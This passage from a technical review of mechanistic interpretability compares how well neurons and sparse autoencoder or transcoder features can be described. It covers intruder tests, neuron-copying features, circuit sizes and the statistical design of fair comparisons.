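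With only four genuine passages, a unit with several subjects often produces more than one that matches none of the others. If the judge picks at random among the unmatched passages, the expected scores are:

| Equally common subjects | Sort eval | Intruder detection |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| 5 | 0.95 | 0.40 |
| 10 | 0.83 | 0.29 |

Real neurons will not match these figures exactly, since one subject may dominate the strongest activations and judges make mistakes. But neurons and features could tie in the sort eval even if neurons have several meanings and features have one.

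Shabalin and Piotrowski found evidence of this in many neurons. They took up to 4,096 strong activations from each of 50 random neurons in layer 22 and grouped each neuron's activations into 16 clusters according to which other neurons were active. A judge then assigned passages to one of two clusters from the same neuron and was right 93% of the time. This shows that passages activating the same neuron can be easy to tell apart, even when they all activate it strongly. It does not show that a typical neuron has 16 meanings, because some of the clusters may be variations on a single theme.

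Paulo and Belrose tested only SAE features, from the small model SmolLM2 135M, so it is not yet known how neurons compare on intruder detection. They served as the human judges and found the intruder 65% of the time across 56 features, and 78% of the time for the strongest activations. Accuracy on the most interpretable features stayed above 75% even at weak activations, while accuracy on the others fell more sharply.

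The meaning of a feature can also change with how strongly it activates. In another version of the test, all five passages activated the feature, but one came from a different part of its activation range. When four passages came from the strongest tenth and one from the weakest tenth, Llama 3.1 70B found the odd one 51% of the time. If a feature only marked whether something was present, the model should have done no better than chance, which is 20%.

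### The judge still matters

Even without a describer, the judge is still a source of error. On the same 56 features, Llama 3.1 8B averaged 27% in intruder detection, barely above chance and far below the human average. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's scores closely matched the humans' in how they ranked the features by difficulty (a rank correlation of 0.85), though they were usually lower. A weak judge could therefore make a good set of units look uninterpretable, just as a weak describer could.

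Paulo and Belrose also tried scoring features without a large model. A small embedding model turned each passage into a vector, and the score measured whether passages that activate a feature were closer to each other than to passages that do not. Most scores were near chance, and their correlation with the human intruder scores was only 0.48. The embedding model represents a whole passage, but a feature may respond to just one token in it.

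Intruder scores and description scores also measure different things. Paulo and Belrose count a feature as interpretable if people can recognise its passages, even if they cannot put the pattern into words. Conversely, a neuron that responds to five clear subjects could have an accurate description listing all five and still do badly in intruder detection. The methods agreed only partly across the 56 features, where human intruder scores had a correlation of 0.69 with fuzzing scores and 0.50 with detection scores.

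*Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) extends intruder detection from language models to a model of protein structure, where 61 of 141 features scored significantly above chance.

### Transcoder features that copy neurons

Shabalin and Piotrowski also found that many transcoder features are near copies of single neurons. They call these copies neuron features. They compared the weights of features and neurons, again treating the two sides of each neuron separately.

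The reason for doing so follows from the formula for a gated neuron, a = Swish(g · x) × (w · x). When g · x is large and positive, Swish(g · x) is close to g · x, and the direction in which the activation rises fastest is approximately

(w · x) g + (g · x) w

If the two factors are about equally large, this points along g + w when the activation is positive. When the activation is negative, w · x is negative and the direction becomes w − g, so the neuron's positive and negative sides detect different directions in the residual stream. A feature counts as a neuron feature if its input weights are close to one of these directions and its output weights are close to the same neuron's output vector. "Close" usually means a cosine similarity above 0.7, where 1 is a perfect match.

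In the second half of Gemma 3 4B's layers, only 7% of the features in one public transcoder meet this standard, but they make up 53% of the features active on a typical token. Neuron features made up more than half of the active features in the later layers for seven of the 13 transcoders tested. The share was much lower for some others, down to 14% for Qwen 3 1.7B, and it was usually lower in early layers.

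The effect of this overlap on a comparison depends on how researchers sample the features. If they draw features at random from the Gemma dictionary, about 7% will be neuron features. If they draw them in proportion to how often they are active, more than half will be, and the comparison will be largely between neurons and copies of neurons. Most description studies sample individual features, so the overlap does not account for the features' higher scores, but those scores come mostly from features that are active less often.

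The rarer features may also be less faithful to the model. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained pairs of transcoders that differed only in their random starting weights. In one pair, with 262,000 features per transcoder, about 21,000 features in one had a close match in the other, and most of these were neuron features. The other features often stayed close to their random starting directions.

A second check measured how small changes in a layer's input affect its output. The neuron features matched the real layer about as well as the full transcoder did (a similarity of about 0.3), while the remaining features on their own reached only 0.05. This suggests that features can be easy to describe without closely reflecting what the layer computes. But the measure covers only small changes, and how many features reappear between runs depends on the training method. With another type of transcoder,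 67,000 features reappeared, of which only about 13,000 were neuron features. The study does not explain what the remaining stable features are.

A feature that copies a neuron may be no clearer than the neuron. One neuron in layer 22 responds to both "red" and "transparent", and so does the feature that copies it in a public transcoder. In a transcoder that Shabalin and Piotrowski trained, two features respond only to "red" at their strongest activations. Their output vectors are approximately weighted sums of four neurons' output vectors, including those of the "red" and "transparent" neuron and another that responds to colours in general. In this case, the transcoder combined several polysemantic neurons into simpler features.

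### Word pairs that single neurons do not isolate

A test with 1,500 common word pairs, such as "social security", shows the same advantage on a larger scale. For each pair, Shabalin and Piotrowski trained a simple classifier to distinguish text containing the pair from text containing only one of the words. They covered the first six layers, where a model often combines neighbouring tokens into larger units.

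The classifier's average AUC was 0.891 with a single neuron from the first layer of Gemma 3 4B and 0.988 with a single transcoder feature. With eight units, it was 0.991 for neurons and 0.996 for features. The neurons therefore contain nearly all the information, but it takes several of them to match one feature.

The contrast was far greater in the passage that activated each chosen unit most strongly, which contained the word pair for 75.6% of the features and none of the neurons. A neuron can thus help detect "social security" even though its strongest activations are about something else, and a description based on those activations would not mention the pair.

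The match rate depends on the training method too. In Qwen 3 4B, it was 21.7% for a transcoder whose training encourages features at several levels of detail, but 2.6% for an ordinary transcoder with a similar AUC. The neurons matched for 0.6% of the pairs. The result of comparing neurons with transcoders can therefore depend heavily on which transcoder is used.

The order reversed on 113 broader classification tasks, including sentiment and toxicity, where the best single neuron in Gemma 3 4B had an average AUC of 0.877 and the best single feature had 0.849. Neurons did better on 70 of the tasks and features on 18, with the rest tied. Shabalin and Piotrowski warn that a neuron may only be correlated with the property being classified and represent something else at its strongest activations. The word-pair results show that this happens, so success at classification is not good evidence that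 a neuron has a clear meaning.

They advise anyone who uses neurons as a baseline to keep about the top 64 per layer on each token and to treat a neuron's positive and negative activations as separate units. By that standard, Ye and colleagues' description scores left out half of the units, because they counted only positive activations as activity. The advice is sensible for gated models, but keeping 64 neurons per layer does not make them activate as rarely as features. A comparison across the activation range would also need to report how often each kind of unit is active.

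### Counting the units in a circuit

Arora and colleagues compared neurons and features by the size of a circuit, a set of units that accounts for a model's behaviour on a task. Their main task was subject–verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. After "The parents", for example, the model should prefer "are" to "is".

They ranked the units by their estimated effect on this preference, kept the top k, and fixed all the others at their average activations. If m is the model's preference for the correct verb, then

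faithfulness = (m with only the circuit active − m with every unit fixed) / (m in the full model − m with every unit fixed)

A score of 1 means that the circuit reproduces the full model's preference. In the reverse test, the circuit was held fixed and the other units were left active. If the circuit contains everything that matters, little of the preference should remain. The fewer units a circuit needs to do well on both tests, the sparser that kind of unit is for the task.

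Earlier circuit studies had found neurons much less sparse than SAE features, but their "neurons" were often the coordinates of the MLP's output, after the projection back to the residual stream. Using the actual neurons, which come before that projection, made the circuits about 100 times smaller.

To see why, suppose for simplicity that one neuron signals to the rest of the model whether the subject is plural. In Llama 3.1 8B, its output vector spreads that signal over 4,096 coordinates. If the vector's entries are all about equally large, a circuit that keeps n of those coordinates passes on only n/4,096 of the signal along that vector. Preserving 90% of the signal would take about 3,700 coordinates, but only one neuron.

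Arora and colleagues attribute the difference to the nonlinear function that acts on each neuron but not on each output coordinate. For the same reason, the coordinates of the residual stream were an easy baseline for Cunningham and colleagues to beat.

### A better way to rank neurons

Even with the right neurons, neuron circuits were still somewhat larger than SAE circuits because of how Arora and colleagues estimated each unit's effect. They first used integrated gradients, the same kind of attribution that picked out "knowledge neurons" in Gemma. This method takes the change in a unit's activation between the original prompt and one with a singular subject instead of a plural one, and multiplies it by the average gradient of the verb preference between those two points. With ten steps, this takes ten backward passes through the model, and the estimates can be noisy in deep networks.

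Their alternative, RelP, needs only one backward pass. It keeps the difference in activation but calculates the gradient in a simplified copy of the model. The copy fixes the attention weights, the normalisation scaling factors and the gating part of Swish at their values for the given prompt. This makes the copy much closer to linear, so the gradient is less affected by abrupt changes elsewhere in the network.

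RelP also has a rule for places where the model multiplies two numbers, as in a gated MLP. For a product p × q, the gradient is q with respect to p and p with respect to q. Multiplying each gradient by the corresponding number gives pq both times, so p and q together receive credit for 2pq. RelP halves the gradients so that the total is pq.

Arora and colleagues used the simplified copy only to rank the units. They tested every circuit in the original model, so errors in the approximation could not make a bad circuit look good. With RelP, about 200 neurons were enough for nearly perfect results, which closed the gap with SAE features on this task. Results from two Gemma 2 models were consistent with this.

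RelP helped neurons more than features, which is a positive interaction between method and unit type. It only slightly improved circuits made from MLP-output SAE features and did not improve those made from residual-stream features.

The earlier comparisons made a mistake that can also affect description scores. A small, faithful circuit proves that a small set of neurons is sufficient, but a large circuit may mean either that many neurons are necessary or that the ranking method failed to find the few that matter. Similarly, a low description score does not rule out a better description.

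An earlier test by Dunefsky and colleagues is open to this objection. They kept the k highest-variance units in one MLP layer and set the others to zero, on a task that involves predicting a later year. A handful of transcoder features recovered most of the model's performance, but it took many more neurons to do the same. A neuron can vary a lot for reasons unrelated to the task, so ranking by variance may have missed the neurons that mattered.

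The comparison with SAEs also has limits. Arora and colleagues allowed an SAE circuit to include the reconstruction error as a single unit, which can carry a lot of information that the features miss. This makes SAE circuits look smaller than they would without that unit. The main results cover only one family of SAEs and a simple grammatical task, and they don't include transcoders. Shabalin and Piotrowski cite other work in which transcoder circuits were more compact than neuron circuits of the same quality, perhaps because a feature can merge several related neurons.

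### Neurons that matter but are hard to describe

A small circuit can still be hard to understand. Arora and colleagues traced a circuit of 257 neurons in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for the question "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" They picked out 23 neurons whose Transluce descriptions were particularly meaningful and sorted them into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Amplifying, suppressing or reversing the neurons in a group changed the model's top answer for five of the six groups. For example, suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name the capital of another state.

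These 23 neurons are only 9% of the circuit, and the selection favoured good descriptions, so they are not a fair sample of how describable the rest are. Some of the chosen descriptions still fit the neuron's role only loosely. One neuron in the "Dallas" group responds mainly to Houston, and one in the "say Austin" group has a description about words ending in "un". Arora and colleagues say that comprehensive circuits still contain too many neurons for a person to interpret easily, and they call for better descriptions and ways to group neurons.

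Arithmetic is a clearer case of useful neurons that ordinary descriptions could miss. Shabalin and Piotrowski build on work by Feucht and colleagues (2026), who traced addition in Llama 3.1 8B to 28 neurons in one layer. Setting those neurons to zero lowered accuracy from about 94% to 24%. Their activity follows repeating numerical patterns, with periods such as 2, 5, 10 and 100. A describer that sees only a few passages full of numbers might reasonably write "numbers", and a reader would learn almost nothing from that about how the neurons help the model add.

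## How the cases differ and what a fair comparison requires

The table covers ten studies that compared neurons with features. "Matched" means that the researchers applied the same rule or model to both kinds of unit, which doesn't guarantee that the rule suits both. A dash means that the study doesn't have that step.

| Study | Subject model | Site | Polarity | Sparsity | Exemplars | Describer | Scorer | Test text |
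|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cunningham and colleagues, MLP layers | Matched | Matched | Matched | Unmatched | Matched | Matched | Matched | Matched |
| Bricken and colleagues | Matched | Matched | Matched | Unmatched | Matched | Matched | Matched | Matched |
| Templeton and colleagues | Matched | Unmatched | Not reported | Unmatched | Matched | Matched | Matched | Matched |
| Paulo and colleagues | Matched | Not reported (neurons' layers) | Not reported | Close for one dictionary | Matched | Matched | Matched | Matched |
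| Chen and colleagues | Matched | Matched | Not reported | Unmatched | Matched | Matched | Matched | Matched |
| Ye and colleagues | Matched | Matched | Unmatched | Unmatched | Matched | Matched | Matched | Matched |
| Gur-Arieh and colleagues | Unmatched | Matched for MLP features | Not reported | Unmatched | Unmatched | Matched | Matched | Matched |
| Kopf and colleagues | Unmatched | Unmatched | Not reported | Unmatched | Matched | Matched | Matched | Matched |
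| Shabalin and Piotrowski, sorting test | Matched | Matched | Matched | Unmatched | Matched | – | Matched | Matched |
| Arora and colleagues | Matched | Matched | – | – | – | – | – | Matched |

Every study that used a describer on both neurons and dictionary features used the same one for both. Describer quality is therefore confounded with unit type mainly when readers compare scores from different studies. OpenAI and Choi and colleagues scored no dictionary features, so any comparison of their neuron scores with feature scores has this problem. Within studies, the usual problems are mismatches in polarity and sparsity between the two kinds of unit, and no study that used written descriptions clearly matched them on both.

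### Crossing units with describers

A crossed design tests every describer on every kind of unit. Suppose that a weak describer and a strong one get these average scores:

| Describer | Neurons | Features | Features' lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 0.20 | 0.45 | 0.25 |
| Strong | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.10 |

All four comparisons use the same units. When neurons and features get the same describer, features lead by 0.25 or 0.10, depending on which one it is. When neurons get the strong describer and features the weak one, neurons lead by 0.05. Reversing that assignment puts features ahead by 0.40.

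The main effect of unit type is the features' average lead over the two describers, (0.25 + 0.10)/2 = 0.175. The main effect of the describer is the average gain from using the strong one. Neurons gain 0.30 and features gain 0.15, so the average is 0.225. The interaction is the difference between those gains, 0.15. Together these reproduce all four scores:

score = 0.4375 + 0.175u + 0.225d − 0.15ud

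where u is ½ for features and −½ for neurons, and d is ½ for the strong describer and −½ for the weak one.

In a mixed pairing, the product ud is the same on both sides and cancels. The features' lead is then 0.175 + 0.225 = 0.40 or 0.175 − 0.225 = −0.05, so it includes the full effect of the describer. With a shared describer, the lead differs from 0.175 by only 0.075, which is half the interaction.

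An interaction may also come from the scoring scale. If the scorer's mistakes keep even perfect descriptions below 0.65, features at 0.60 have almost no room to improve. A better describer would raise neuron scores more than feature scores, even if it were no better suited to neurons. Repeating the test with a more accurate scorer would show whether the interaction remains.

### The same describer or the best one for each

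Using the same describer for neurons and sparse features shows which of the two a particular pipeline describes better. This is useful to someone who plans to run that pipeline, but the result might differ with another describer. Using the best available describer for each shows how well researchers can currently describe each kind of unit.

Suppose a third describer, trained on neurons, scores 0.57 for neurons and 0.50 for features. With this describer used for both, neurons lead by 0.07. With the strong general describer used for both, features lead by 0.10. With the best describer for each, features lead by 0.03, because the best feature score is still 0.60 and the best neuron score is now 0.57.

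Comparing the best scores is fair only if researchers have put similar effort into both kinds of unit.

### Layer, polarity and sparsity

The neurons and features should come from the same layer and the same step of the computation. In the output test of Gur-Arieh and colleagues, about 66% of descriptions of residual-stream features passed, compared with 45–50% for MLP features. Taking features from a different place in the model can therefore change the result by more than the 12.7-point gap between neurons and MLP features in the same study.

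In gated models, the positive and negative sides of a neuron should count as separate units. Shabalin and Piotrowski found that strong positive and strong negative activations are about equally common, so a test that ignores negative values misses roughly half of the strong activity. They also found that the two sides respond to nearly perpendicular input directions, so one short description is unlikely to fit both.

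Puri and colleagues handle polarity differently, by taking the absolute value of scores that measure how well a unit's activations separate text about the described subject from other text. A neuron that responds to its subject with strongly negative values can then score well. But a useless description that by chance separates the texts slightly in either direction also scores above zero.

For sparsity, the aim is for neurons and features to be active equally often. If L features are active on the average token, the number of neurons to keep is

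k = L × (number of neuron sides) / (number of live features)

The layer of Gemma 2 2B that Ye and colleagues studied has 18,432 neuron sides and 16,384 features. Nearly all the features are live, and about 100 are active at once. For neurons to be active as often as features, k would have to be about 112. Ye and colleagues used 10, so their neurons were active much less often than the features. For Gemma 3 4B, the same formula gives a k of 5 or 6, but Shabalin and Piotrowski used 64, so their neurons were active much more often than the features.

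No single k is right for every model, so it is safer to test several. Karvonen and colleagues recommend comparing SAEs at several levels between 20 and 200 active features, because many evaluation scores depend strongly on sparsity. A comparison could test neurons over the same range and plot both sets of scores against how often the average unit is active.

The cut-off should also apply to each layer separately. In Qwen 3 models, the activation a neuron needs to enter the top k grows about tenfold from early to late layers, so a single ranking across the whole model would mostly select neurons in late layers.

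Transcoder features that copy neurons can be used to measure the effect of sparsity directly. In layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, such a feature is typically active about a third as often as its neuron, and in a subset of the neuron's contexts. Scoring each feature and its neuron would show how much a higher threshold raises the score when the meaning stays nearly the same.

### Exemplars and test text

Exemplars for both kinds of unit should come from the same text. Gur-Arieh and colleagues used Transluce's activation data for neurons and Neuronpedia's for most features, so the excerpts given to the describer came from different corpora. Shabalin and Piotrowski recorded neuron and feature activations on the same sample of 10 million tokens.

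The choice of corpus also affects which features researchers can test. In the larger Gemma dictionary that Paulo and colleagues studied, 30% of features were active 200 times or fewer in their web text, but only 15% were that rare in the Pile, another large text collection. Median detection scores were close, at 0.74 for the web text and 0.76 for the Pile, so similar scores can come from different sets of features.

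Inactive text must be chosen just as carefully. A model can read the description and write sentences that should not activate the unit, but this text then depends on the description, so it can be easier for one kind of unit than for the other. Puri and colleagues instead sample ordinary text at random, partly because asking a model to avoid a subject can bias what it writes.

The weakness of random text is that it seldom contains near misses. Paulo and colleagues suggest looking for counterexamples among features whose output directions are similar to the tested feature's. The same method would work for neurons, using the output vector of each side.

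A top-k rule can also make the labels misleading. With k = 32, a neuron ranked 33rd on a token counts as inactive, even if the text fits its description perfectly. Leaving out passages where the neuron ranks just below the cut-off would reduce such errors. A fair comparison would also have to leave out passages where a feature falls just below its threshold.

The final test needs text that was not used to write or choose the descriptions. Choosing a layer by its test score can inflate the results, just as choosing a draft description that way can. In their sparse probing tests, Shabalin and Piotrowski picked the layer with the highest test score for each task. They did this for both neurons and features, which probably limits the bias in the comparison, but both sets of scores are likely to be somewhat too high.

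Scores should be reported separately for each tenth of the activation range, because an average over the whole range can't show whether neurons score worse than sparse features everywhere or only at weak activations. The sparsity rule also affects the lower tenths, since a smaller k removes a neuron's weakest activations. The strongest passages usually stay the same, so k has little effect on a test limited to them.

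### Drafts, tuning and the scorer

Neurons and features should get the same number of draft descriptions, since keeping the best of many raises the score. Even then, neurons may gain more if their drafts vary more in quality. That gain is a real benefit of searching over drafts, as long as it holds on text that wasn't used to choose among them. Reporting the score of a single draft as well would show how much the comparison depends on the search.

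Equal tuning means giving each kind of unit the same number of attempts to find a good prompt, using units that are not in the final test. The prompt's worked examples should include both neurons and features, or each kind should have its own set.

The scorer should have been trained on neither kind of unit, or equally on both. A describer tuned to one scorer can also do well on that scorer's test without improving on other measures. Puri and colleagues checked Transluce's neuron descriptions with several other measures. The 10% of descriptions with the highest simulation scores were only slightly better than average at producing text that activates the neuron. They did worse on purity, which measures whether strong activations occur only on the described subject.

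Puri and colleagues also wrote new descriptions with a prompted model. These were slightly worse at producing activating text but clearly better on purity. The researchers suggest that Transluce's describer learned to do well on simulation in a way that made its descriptions worse in other respects. But they had used their own measures to improve their prompts, so the comparison may favour their descriptions in the same way.

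Repeating the scoring with a different model is a useful check, especially for borderline passages. When Puri and colleagues compared other models' ratings with GPT-4o's, GPT-4o-mini agreed on 93% of passages without the described subject and 79% of those that clearly expressed it, but on only 45% of those that partly did. If weakly activating passages fit neuron descriptions only loosely, changing the scorer could affect neurons' scores more than features' scores.

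Different scoring methods can also give the same description very different scores. One Gemma feature studied by Paulo and colleagues responds to web addresses with query parameters. Its description scored 0.97 in fuzzing and 0.19 in simulation. In fuzzing, the scorer only had to recognise marked tokens as part of such an address, but in simulation it had to predict which parts of the address would be active. A difference between neurons and features is more convincing if it appears with more than one method.

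### Controls and description length

One control that helps show what a score means is to give each unit the description of another unit of the same kind. This shuffled baseline shows how high a score can get when the description has nothing to do with the unit. Neurons and features each need their own baseline, because the one for neurons may be higher if their descriptions tend to be broad enough to fit other neurons as well.

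The other control runs the whole pipeline on a model with random weights, with the same sparsity rule for both kinds of unit. The useful comparison is then

(features, trained − features, random) − (neurons, trained − neurons, random)

This removes the part of the features' lead that would exist even if the model had learned nothing.

Description length needs a limit because extra details give generated sentences more chances to activate a unit. Extra details can also lower a score, because a shorter description may be easier to match with text the subject model produces, as Gur-Arieh and colleagues suggest. Paulo and colleagues expect shorter descriptions to be more useful, but their scores don't account for length.

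Researchers could set the same limit on description length for each unit or for the whole layer. Gemma 3 4B has 20,480 neuron sides in a layer, and the Gemma transcoder has about 175,000 live features for the layer measured. If each feature gets 26 tokens, the same total length allows about 222 tokens per neuron side. A limit per unit shows which units are easier to describe briefly, while a limit per layer shows which set of descriptions is more informative. Comparing scores at several lengths would cover both.

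### Differences that remain

Some differences will remain however careful the design is. A layer has a fixed number of neurons, while researchers choose the size of a dictionary, and that choice affects what the features represent. When Shabalin and Piotrowski increased a transcoder from about 32,000 to 256,000 features, the share of neurons with at least one close copy among the features rose from 78% to 93%.

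Features and neurons can also divide up a layer in very different ways. Ye and colleagues compared the output vectors of 9,216 neurons and 16,384 transcoder features in one layer of Gemma 2 2B. Only 527 features had a cosine similarity above 0.9 with a neuron, and 66% had no similarity above 0.3 with any neuron. In samples of about 50 unmatched features and 50 unmatched neurons, a rater could interpret 20 of the features and 9 of the neurons. An average score doesn't show which parts of the layer's behaviour are easy to describe.

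Dead features raise a different problem, because whether a feature counts as dead depends on the text used to test it. Paulo and colleagues found that 15% of features in the larger Gemma dictionary never activated on 10 million tokens of web text split into short passages. The figure fell to 5% when the passages were as long as those used in training.

Reporting the average both with and without the excluded features would show how much they matter. In the Gemma 3 4B transcoder, about 67% of the features were active at least once in the sample. If those scored 0.75 on average and the rest counted as chance, the overall score would be

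0.67 × 0.75 + 0.33 × 0.50 ≈ 0.67

Excluding rare features is harder to justify than excluding dead ones, since some may represent unusual subjects that the model does use.

Reconstruction error can't be equalised either. A sparse dictionary and the top k neurons both lose part of a layer's output, and which loses more depends on the measure. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained a linear correction to the output of the top neurons and found that these neurons then preserved the model's predictions better than transcoders did, although the transcoders still reproduced the layer's output more accurately. A comparison should therefore report both measures alongside the description scores.

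### Averaging over units or activations

A unit-weighted average counts each unit once, while an activation-weighted average counts it in proportion to how often it is active:

unit-weighted = Σ sᵢ / N

activation-weighted = Σ fᵢsᵢ / Σ fᵢ

where sᵢ is the unit's score, fᵢ is how often it is active and N is the number of units. The unit-weighted average estimates how good the description of a randomly chosen unit is. The activation-weighted average is closer to what someone finds when reading the descriptions of the units active on a typical token.

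The unit-weighted and activation-weighted averages can differ a lot for transcoder features, because features that copy neurons are active much more often than the rest. Two-thirds of the way through Gemma 3 4B, these copies make up 13% of live features but 64% of feature activations, if a cosine similarity above 0.6 counts as a copy. If the copies scored 0.55 on average and the other features scored 0.80, the unit-weighted average over live features would be 0.77 and the activation-weighted average would be 0.64. If neurons scored 0.60 on both averages, the features' lead would be 0.17 when weighted by unit but only 0.04 when weighted by activation.

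The same weighting has to apply to neurons. A fixed top-k rule can leave some neurons active far more often than others, so their two averages may differ as well. Weighting by the size of each activation, or by its effect on the output, would give other averages. Researchers should choose the weighting before they know the results, because otherwise they could pick whichever one favours their preferred unit.

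### How many units to test

To detect a true difference δ between the averages of two equally large groups, the number of units needed in each group is about

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ² / δ²

where σ is the standard deviation of scores between units. The 1.96 sets a 5% risk of finding a difference when there is none, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a difference of size δ.

With σ = 0.27 and δ = 0.05, this gives about 460 units in each group. A standard deviation of 0.27 is plausible for simulation scores. The five Pythia features that Cunningham and colleagues list have one of 0.28, though five is far too few for a reliable estimate. Detection and fuzzing scores seem to vary less. In the fuzzing results of Paulo and colleagues, the middle half of the features in the larger Gemma dictionary scored between 0.67 and 0.86, which suggests a standard deviation of about 0.14. (The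 ±0.27 that Ye and colleagues print beside some scores is probably 2σ, not σ.)

| True difference | Units per group, σ = 0.27 | Units per group, σ = 0.14 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 458 | 124 |
| 0.10 | 115 | 31 |
| 0.25 | 19 | 5 |

Templeton and colleagues scored 100 features and 100 neurons, and inspected 50 of each by hand. With 100 per group and a standard deviation of 0.27, the standard error of the difference is 0.038. A study of that size could detect a large gap, but it would detect a true difference of 0.05 only about 26% of the time. Finding no significant difference would therefore be weak evidence that neurons and features score nearly the same. Only observed differences above about 0.075 would be significant, so a significant result would overestimate a true difference of 0.05.

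Showing that two groups are equivalent requires a different test. Researchers first choose a margin, such as 0.05, and then check that the whole confidence interval for the difference lies within that margin of zero. If the true difference is zero and σ is 0.27, the test needs about 500 units per group to have an 80% chance of showing equivalence.

Measuring an interaction takes more data. Detecting an interaction of 0.05 would require about 916 units in each of the four groups if each combination of unit type and describer used different units. Giving both describers the same units greatly reduces the number needed, because a unit that is hard for one describer is often hard for the other. If the two describers' scores have a correlation of 0.57, about 394 neurons and 394 features are enough. The 0.57 is the intraclass correlation that van der Ben and colleagues found for features when they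 changed the describer, and the correlation for neurons may differ.

Activation weights increase the number needed, because a few very active units can dominate the average. The effective sample size is

(Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ²

where wᵢ is the weight of each unit. If a tenth of 460 units have ten times the weight of the others, the sample is worth only about 152 equally weighted units. Choosing units in proportion to how often they are active, and then taking a plain average, avoids most of this loss.

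Testing more units does not remove errors that all of them share, such as those from the choice of corpus. A comparison should therefore repeat the whole test on several corpora, using the same text for both neurons and features each time, and report how much the gap between the two varies.
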